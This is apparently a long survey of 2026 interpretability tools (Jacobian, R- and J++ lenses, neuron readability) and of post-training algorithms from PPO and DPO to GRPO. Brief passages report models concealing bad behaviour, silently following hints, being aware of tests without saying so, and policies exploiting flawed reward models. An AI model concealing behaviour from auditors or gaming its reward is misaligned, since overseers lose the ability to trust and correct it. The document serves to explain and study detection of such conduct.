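In an invented example with two numbers per activation, W scores "dog" by the first number and "Paris" by the second. For the activation (2, 0.5), the logit lens ranks "dog" first. If the later layers swap the two numbers on average, J(ℓ) turns the activation into (0.5, 2), and the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" first.

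Averaging over prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to output from how the model uses it in one context. Including later tokens matters because a model often retrieves information before using it. At the word "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model may already represent "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the work, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* attributes most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later tokens. Versions restricted to a single token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

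The reviewer also explains why derivatives work better here than regression, which is used in an older method called the tuned lens. Regression predicts the final activation from the current one, so it can pick up ideas the model hasn't computed yet. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off much further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains.

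### Evidence and limits

The best evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from changing intermediate steps. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first identify France and then look up its capital, or it might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital. In the second case, replacing the direction for "France" and replacing the direction for "Paris" should change the answer about equally often. In the relevant layers of Anthropic's model, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer. The reviewer replicated many of the results in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, but the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

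Anthropic's researchers also compare the concepts that the lens finds to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a small store of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The reviewer thinks the evidence for some kind of working memory is strong, but that the lens is only an approximate way to read it.

The lens has directions only for single tokens. If a model splits "22" into two tokens, one per digit, the lens has no direction for the number, even if the model does. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's output is mostly noise. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many combinations of token directions can produce the same activation.

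Changing activations with the lens can mislead too. Anthropic's researchers found that removing concepts such as "fake" could bring out bad behaviour the model had concealed. But removing the direction for a word may also stop the model from writing that word, which affects everything it writes afterwards. The reviewer therefore recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on the review described a test of whether a public lens could detect that a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that only counted words scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

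The lens needs little enough compute for a university group to use it. In the original experiments, ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand, and the reviewer used 25. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end processors. A coding agent reproduced the method fairly well from the paper, though the reviewer advises checking the result by hand. Auditing agents did moderately better with the lens than with sparse autoencoders and about as well as with NLAs in some settings, but much worse at explaining why a model switched languages.

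### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Other researchers soon suspected that some of the noise in early layers came from how the lens computes derivatives. The calculation works backwards through the model one layer at a time, and errors can build up. *R-Lens* keeps the same average but changes the rules for passing derivatives backwards, using a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation.

One of its rules applies when a model multiplies two numbers. Suppose they are 3 and 2, so the product is 6. With ordinary derivatives, each number's contribution is its value times its derivative, which gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3. These add up to 12, twice the real output. The new rule halves both contributions, so they add up to 6. Two other rules treat the scaling factor in normalization and part of the nonlinear function in each MLP layer as constants.

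This made a large difference in early layers. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14. Removing the R-lens direction for such an intermediate concept generally damaged the model's answers more than removing the Jacobian lens direction, which suggests that the earlier readings were not just associations. The smallest models showed no overall improvement, and the gain was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Since most of these concepts appear in later layers anyway, the R-lens is more useful for following a computation than for detecting whether a concept is present.

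In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It deals with noise from particular token positions by grouping the activations at each layer into clusters, computing a Jacobian for each cluster and combining the Jacobians with learned weights. Suppose three equally large clusters give values of 0.5, 0.7 and −3.0 for one entry of the Jacobian. The ordinary average is −0.6. If the last cluster is noise and gets a weight of zero, and the other two are weighted equally, the entry becomes 0.6. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard bad clusters in this way.

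The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules, then filters out irrelevant tokens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, but they present the work as preliminary.

| Lens | Linear map for each layer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | None: it uses the activation unchanged |
| Jacobian lens | Average of ordinary derivatives |
| R-lens | Average of derivatives computed with modified rules |
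| J++ lens | Weighted combination of cluster averages, with the R-lens rules |

All three successors to the logit lens produce one matrix per layer, so someone who wrote analysis code for the Jacobian lens in July could replace the matrices in October and keep the rest of the code. They would still have to recheck any conclusions about early layers.

Parameter decomposition starts from a model's weights instead of its activations. It splits weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes to another, then groups the pieces into mechanisms. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal experiment by Mayner at Goodfire, changed only the grouping rule. Grouping pieces that matter on the same inputs recovered the known mechanisms better than a rule based on the geometry of gradients, which Mayner had expected to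 work best.

### Are neurons already clean?

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay overview from September 2026, describes a field that had given up on finding one correct technique. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposed going back to the oldest technique, looking at neurons. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which introduced superposition through the example of a car detector spread over dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his colleagues misread this example. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

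According to Cammarata, no later neuron combines the dog neurons' signals to recover the car. He thinks the supposed dog neurons detect poses that dogs, cars and other objects share, and he counts more than a hundred such neurons in the network. He says he knows of no other published circuit of the kind *Zoom In* described.

He similarly thinks the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V-shaped outlines, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. The important test is whether this theme predicts the neuron's response to new images, because people can easily invent a common theme for images they have already seen.

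Cammarata calls the general process recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and branches into related ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final set of inputs it responds to looks arbitrary to anyone who has not followed its training.

He also trained versions of the image network with newer architectural features, without changing its size or training data. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. They did not mix unrelated concepts more often, as would be expected if networks combine concepts when they run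 out of space.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the new reading of old images, but an earlier result is a reason for caution. Anthropic had changed a language model's architecture, which raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain from 35% to 60%. According to the summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the change may have made other features harder to find. A higher share of explainable neurons does not prove that the whole network has become easier to understand.

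### Counting the jobs of a neuron

A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. Based on audits he describes as preliminary, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

The estimate depends on how much weak activity counts. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on texts about the Titanic, 4 on texts about other voyages and 2 on texts about steam engines. It responds to one topic if researchers ignore anything below half the maximum, but three if they include anything above a tenth. Bricken and colleagues used the whole range of activations in their 2023 scoring.

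Cammarata says that counting weaker activity mostly adds related meanings and does not make neurons unintelligible. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activity, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against taking any single score too seriously and included one partly because early readers wanted a rough number.

Headlines compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, but that project studied a much older model, GPT-2 XL, with weaker tools and a different measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Because both figures are for GPT-2 XL, a change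 of model cannot explain the increase from 1.7% to 70%, but the comparison does not show how much of it came from better tools and how much from a more generous definition.

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too generous. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but not a major change to the overall picture, and that several of the example neurons still seemed to him to have multiple meanings. He also doubts that understanding individual neurons would fully explain a model. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could help with a dangerous plan when it is active together with one for socks, and labelling both neurons would not reveal this.

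People outside interpretability were more enthusiastic. According to thezvi, a newsletter that collected responses, some OpenAI employees compared the essay to historic breakthroughs, while interpretability researchers including Leo Gao thought it was merely fine. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful response from the same month, says Cammarata may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from that.

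### Clean neurons and overlapping features

The dispute is also confusing because polysemanticity and superposition are different. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* describes several ways a neuron can have multiple meanings without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two features with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons.

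So a mixed neuron does not prove superposition, which supports Cammarata's criticism of the early evidence. Even if the neurons are clean, superposition could still occur elsewhere, such as in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own and could hold more features than dimensions. Evidence for superposition also comes from language models, where *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of both superposition and single-meaning neurons.

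Cammarata wants researchers to read neurons, follow data through them and test explanations with many experiments, without first training a second network to untangle the neurons. He says this should at least be one of the field's tools. He also suggests that it might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that idea highly speculative. If he is right, the case for sparse dictionaries of MLP neurons becomes weaker, but NLAs and the Jacobian lens are less affected because they read the residual stream.

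Anthropic kept working on several of these approaches during 2026. In June, a month after the NLA paper, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* and introduced a new variant. The company's clearest practical commitment was to auditing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to use NLAs in future pre-release audits to check whether models were aware of being tested without saying so.

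## From PPO to DPO, 2017–2024

Post-training techniques also replaced one another in the same years. After 2022, many researchers copied OpenAI's PPO-based procedure. By 2024, many open models used DPO, which needs about half as many models in memory as PPO. That year, however, researchers found that PPO could give better results than DPO on the same data.

### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. RLHF was already several years old. Researchers had developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later used it to train models that summarize text. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers, in three steps:

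1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. The researchers used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to score well with the reward model, on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

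A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

The reward model uses the preference formula given earlier, which is called the Bradley–Terry formula and dates from 1952. With r for a response's reward, the full version is:

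P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

In the earlier example about the blue sky, rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 gave a probability of 0.82. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response to prompt x and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimizes:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A, which the model scored higher, and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. This is logistic regression on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards therefore leaves the loss unchanged, a property that DPO later relied on.

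The last step maximizes the average of:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π is the policy, y is a response sampled from it, π₀ is the frozen fine-tuned model, and β is the penalty weight. The logarithm, averaged over many responses, is the KL penalty. This step made the model worse at some standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in ordinary next-token training.

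Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences. But contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learned from noisy judgements.

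### What PPO's clip does

PPO was designed for games and robot control. For each sampled action, it maximizes:

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The probability ratio ρ is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. If ρ falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the clip function sets it to the nearest end of that range.

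The ratio ρ lets researchers reuse samples. Generating responses is slow, so they usually take several training steps on each batch (Lambert gives one to four as common practice). On the first step, the current policy is identical to the one that generated the batch, so ρ is 1. If that step raises a response's probability from 0.4 to 0.5, ρ becomes 1.25. Multiplying by ρ corrects for the slightly outdated samples, but without a limit on ρ, the updates can be destructively large.

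The clip provides the limit. In the sky example, response A had an advantage of +0.9 and response B had one of −0.6. With ε = 0.2, there are four cases outside the permitted range:

| Advantage | ρ | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Minimum | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.08 | None |
| +0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.45 | More likely |
| −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.48 | None |
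| −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.90 | −0.72 | −0.90 | Less likely |

Once training has moved a response's probability far enough in the right direction, PPO's objective is flat, so moving it further brings no gain. The objective still corrects moves in the wrong direction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* describes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values as a pessimistic bound, because it never exceeds the unclipped value. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), the clip approximates the limit on policy changes in TRPO, an older algorithm, with less computation.

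The clip compares the policy with its own version from a few steps earlier, while the KL penalty compares it with the original fine-tuned model. The InstructGPT recipe used both because thousands of small steps could each stay within the clip's range and still move the policy far from that original model.

For language models, PPO usually treats each token as a separate action. The reward model scores only the finished response, so PPO also needs a running estimate of the score that a partial response will eventually receive. That brings the number of models in memory to four:

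- **Policy:** the model in training, which generates the responses.
- **Reference model:** a frozen copy for calculating the KL penalty.
- **Reward model:** a frozen model that scores finished responses.
- **Value model:** a second model in training, which predicts the score from each token onwards.

Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

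### Deriving DPO

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford started from the objective that PPO also maximizes, the reward minus the KL penalty.

For any fixed reward, the policy that maximizes this objective is:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms, solving for r, and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL between π and π*. The first term does not depend on π, and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

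In the sky example, π₀ gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and their rewards are 2.0 and 0.5. With β = 0.5, the numerators are 0.4 × e⁴ = 21.84 and 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63, and Z is their sum, 23.47. The best policy therefore gives A a probability of 0.93 and B a probability of 0.07. With β = 2, A gets only 0.59. Calculating Z is easy with two responses, but a language model has far too many possible responses to sum over.

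Solving the formula for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

For A, this is 0.42 + 1.58 = 2.00, and for B it is −1.08 + 1.58 = 0.50. The term with Z is 1.58 for both because it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so that term cancels and Z does not need to be known. The difference is 0.42 − (−1.08) = 1.50, the same as 2.00 − 0.50.

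Rafailov and colleagues then replaced π* with the policy in training and fitted it to the preference pairs as if it were a reward model. The DPO loss is:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred response, and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, the probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log(0.574), or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69.

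Each update raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, weighted by one minus the probability of the annotator's choice. The weight here is 0.426. If the policy ranked the pair correctly with a probability of 0.95, the weight would be 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs the policy gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

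### Why DPO spread

DPO needs only the policy and the frozen reference model, and the policy generates no text during training. Researchers could download a public set of preference pairs and train on it with code much like that used for supervised fine-tuning. They also had fewer settings to tune than with PPO.

DPO's first results were encouraging, though the models had at most 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO won 57%. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO 58% of the time. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than its base model, so that test provides little evidence of how DPO compares with well-tuned PPO.

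*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) attributes DPO's popularity among open-source developers to its ease of use, and lists TÜLU 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the successful models that used it. Many of these developers could not easily have run PPO at all, so DPO could spread without being better than PPO.

### DPO and PPO on the same data

In 2024, two groups tested whether DPO's convenience came with weaker performance. They mostly used models from 2023, so their scores help explain the debate at the time but do not show which algorithm works best on current models.

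Ivison and colleagues trained TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, with both PPO and DPO on five preference datasets. DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The PPO models wrote out their reasoning more often, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

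PPO also scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, but the whole advantage came from one dataset, a 2023 collection of user votes from the Chatbot Arena website. Training on that data with DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, while PPO lowered it to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were slightly worse than DPO's on average.

The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average by only 0.6 points, mostly through higher math scores. PPO also beat DPO on the newer Llama 3 8B, 64.9 to 64.1, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

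Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found larger differences. They noted that DPO did well on academic benchmarks, while the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, had been trained with PPO. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten for the final tests. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless fragments. The task favoured PPO in one respect, because running the programs on tests gave a far more reliable reward than a learned reward model would.

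Xu and colleagues also found that PPO could fail badly with the wrong settings. On the introductory problems of another coding benchmark, APPS, supervised fine-tuning scored 38.6%, and a basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages in each batch raised PPO's score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%. A group that stopped at the basic version could easily have concluded that PPO did not work. Even the best version did not help the smallest Code Llama model, which scored 29.4% with PPO and 30.0% without it.

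### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

PPO generates new responses from the current policy throughout training, so if the policy starts to produce an unusual kind of response, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of responses, often written by a different model, and that set may not include any responses of that kind.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The data contain one pair, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss is as low as possible whenever the second response has a probability of zero, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes it. This policy makes the preferred response less likely and moves nearly all the probability to a response that nobody judged. PPO's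 KL penalty rules this policy out because the reference model never produces the third response.

The same thing can happen with the loss worked out above, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, but they make the preferred response only 37% as likely as it was before training. A developer who watches only the loss would not notice this drop. Preferred and rejected responses often share many words, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other. The toy example shows that this can happen even with a perfect loss, but it doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

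PPO can exploit a flawed reward model, and Xu and colleagues proved that any policy it reaches this way also minimizes the DPO loss. Removing the reward model therefore does not solve the problem of poor coverage in the preference data.

One remedy is iterative DPO, in which researchers sample responses from the current model, use a reward model to choose the better ones, train on the new pairs, and repeat. Xu and colleagues tried this on a safety dataset with Llama 2 7B. Ordinary DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time, or 71.8% if the model was first fine-tuned on safe examples from the same dataset. Several rounds of the iterative method raised the rate to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%.

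The iterative version of DPO was less helpful than PPO, scoring −2.96 to PPO's 1.69, and solved only 3.2% of CodeContests problems. It also brings back the reward model and the slow generation of responses, so it loses much of what made DPO attractive.

### The return to REINFORCE

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) kept the fresh samples and simplified PPO instead. PPO was designed for policies that start out almost random, where a bad update can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the researchers argued that it needs less protection. In their experiments, PPO's clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference.

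They went back to REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as one action. Its update is the average of:

(R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

This is the core update described earlier, with a baseline, b, subtracted from the KL-penalized reward, R. The baseline can be the average reward so far in training, so there is no value model to train.

A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. If three responses have rewards of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6, their baselines are 0.8, 1.3 and 1.5, and their advantages are +1.2, −0.3 and −0.9. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. GRPO, published the same month, uses a very similar comparison.

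Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on summarization and dialogue with Llama and Pythia models. A basic REINFORCE-style algorithm beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the model and dataset, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO in every case. These results support the case for fresh samples, but they do not settle whether REINFORCE can match a well-tuned PPO on harder tasks. The study did not report results on programming, where Xu and colleagues saw PPO's largest advantage, and Xu and colleagues did not test REINFORCE.

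### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Other researchers kept DPO's basic approach but changed one of its assumptions.

IPO, introduced in October 2023, addresses a problem with converting preferences into rewards. If annotators always choose A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula implies an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.55 at a margin of 0.3 to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. As a result, the policy can drift far from the reference model. IPO instead uses a squared error that is smallest at a chosen finite margin.

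KTO, from February 2024, needs only single responses labeled good or bad, rather than pairs. A company might already have such labels from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. KTO's loss draws on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses.

SimPO, from May 2024, removes the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so that length alone does not change the score, and requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

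These variants can matter when the data do not suit DPO, as with unpaired labels. They were less important as general replacements because, as Ivison and colleagues reported in June 2024, comparisons had found that most DPO variants perform about equally well. Someone who knew DPO could learn any of them by studying a change to one line of the loss.

Theorists kept working on DPO's assumptions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) cites a 2026 conference paper, *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it*. In statistics, a model is misspecified when its assumptions do not fit the process that produced the data.

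### What developers ran

Developers rarely used any of these algorithms alone. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, outline the recipes for several well-known models:

| Model | Date | Training after the initial stage |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Supervised fine-tuning, then repeated rounds of rejection sampling and PPO |
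| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |

In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and developers keep the ones a reward model scores highest. For Llama 2, Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single score can hide a conflict between the two.

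Meta replaced PPO with DPO in Llama 3 but kept a reward model to filter responses. The best models from each round generated the responses for the next, which kept the data closer to the current policy than in ordinary DPO. This let Meta avoid the difficulty of running PPO while keeping some of the benefit of fresh samples.

In June 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* recommended PPO with a large reward model for the best performance. Many of the researchers who wrote it worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which released Tülu 3 five months later. For Tülu 3, the institute used DPO for preference training and reinforcement learning only for tasks whose answers a program could check. PPO's small average advantage on benchmarks was evidently not enough to make it the default for preference training.

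DPO was popular among open developers, but Lambert and Timbers describe the closed models of 2024 as using many stages of RLHF, so open recipes do not show what every company did. DPO also was not replaced within a year. Olmo 3, an open model from December 2025, still used it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

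## From GRPO to distillation from specialist models, 2024–2026

While open developers were switching to DPO, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek kept PPO's practice of training on fresh samples from the model but removed its value model. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), became prominent almost a year later, when DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model R1. Other groups then found and corrected several faults in it. By mid-2026, several developers had switched from training their final model mainly with reinforcement learning to training specialist models with it and distilling those into a general model.

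### Four responses to one question

PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy and can be hard to train, so the researchers behind *DeepSeekMath* used a group's average reward instead. For response i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the policy generates four responses and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped ratio, with the KL penalty moved from the reward into the loss.

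If all four responses are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the question, although generating the responses took just as much compute.

DeepSeek's researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions, generating 64 responses to each. The model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH dataset. It also improved on every other benchmark they tried, including ones in Chinese.

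The first published experiment with GRPO used only one update per batch of responses, so the probability ratio was always 1 and PPO's clip had no effect. This made the method close to REINFORCE with a group average as the baseline.

A side experiment supported the case for fresh samples. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on its own correct responses, sampled either once from the starting model or continually from the current one. The two versions performed about equally well early in training, but the one trained on fresh samples was clearly better by the end.

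### Verifiable rewards and DeepSeek-R1

GRPO does not require a verifiable reward, and DeepSeek's researchers first used it with a learned reward model. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University instead used a rule that gave a response +1 if its final answer matched the known one and −1 otherwise. Such rules can wrongly parse answers in unusual formats, so the researchers had a language model rewrite their 17,000 maths problems to have whole-number answers. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the model changed the problem so that the answer was a + b + c.

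For programming, the rule is usually a set of tests. This kind of verifiable reward is simple to state but can take a lot of engineering. The Chinese company Xiaomi trained its model MiMo-V2-Flash on more than 100,000 coding tasks, many of them based on real bug reports and requests on GitHub. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), its automatic system for setting up the software that each task needs worked only 70% of the time.

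Many developers could drop the KL penalty for such tasks because a rule that compares two numbers works equally well on unfamiliar responses, unlike a learned reward model. But the rule checks only the answer, so a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still earns the full reward. The rule also cannot measure whether a reply is helpful, so Xiaomi used another language model with written criteria for that.

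Lambert and Timbers trace the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3 in November 2024. Two months later, DeepSeek-R1 made the approach central to post-training. DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. R1 went through four stages: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, supervised fine-tuning on selected responses from the model, and a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then distilled R1 into smaller models. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success, so someone choosing what to learn in 2024, before R1's release, could easily have overlooked the algorithm.

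### Long wrong answers

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) questioned whether this meant the model was learning to reflect on its work, as many researchers believed. DeepSeek's base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

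GRPO's formula could also lengthen responses by itself, because it averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones.

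Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different bias, towards questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If the model gets one of 16 responses right on one question and eight of 16 on another, the advantages for the harder question are on average 23% as large as those for the easier one without the division, and 48% as large with it.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 now has advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the change maintained accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter.

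Lambert shows that these advantages are the same as RLOO's up to a constant. With four responses the constant is 4/3, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into +1 and −0.33. The correction was thus a return to the simpler method that Ahmadian and colleagues had tested. Lambert also gives a reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation. Doing so gives more weight to a question that the model solves once in 16 attempts, which may be the most useful kind for training.

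Liu and colleagues found the same length fault in all five of the popular open PPO implementations they checked. Each divided the loss by the length of the response, which PPO's formula does not do, so anyone using these libraries was running a slightly different algorithm from the one in the PPO paper. The researchers suspected that programmers had carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

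A fault in an algorithm does not necessarily overturn results obtained with it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used ordinary GRPO to compare training on correct and incorrect responses. Repeating the experiment with the corrected version showed the same trends.

### Reproducing R1

The group from ByteDance and Tsinghua found other problems when it tried to match DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek had reported 47% on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, after training the open model Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning. The group reached only 30% with ordinary GRPO. Other teams had had similar trouble, and the group suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details.

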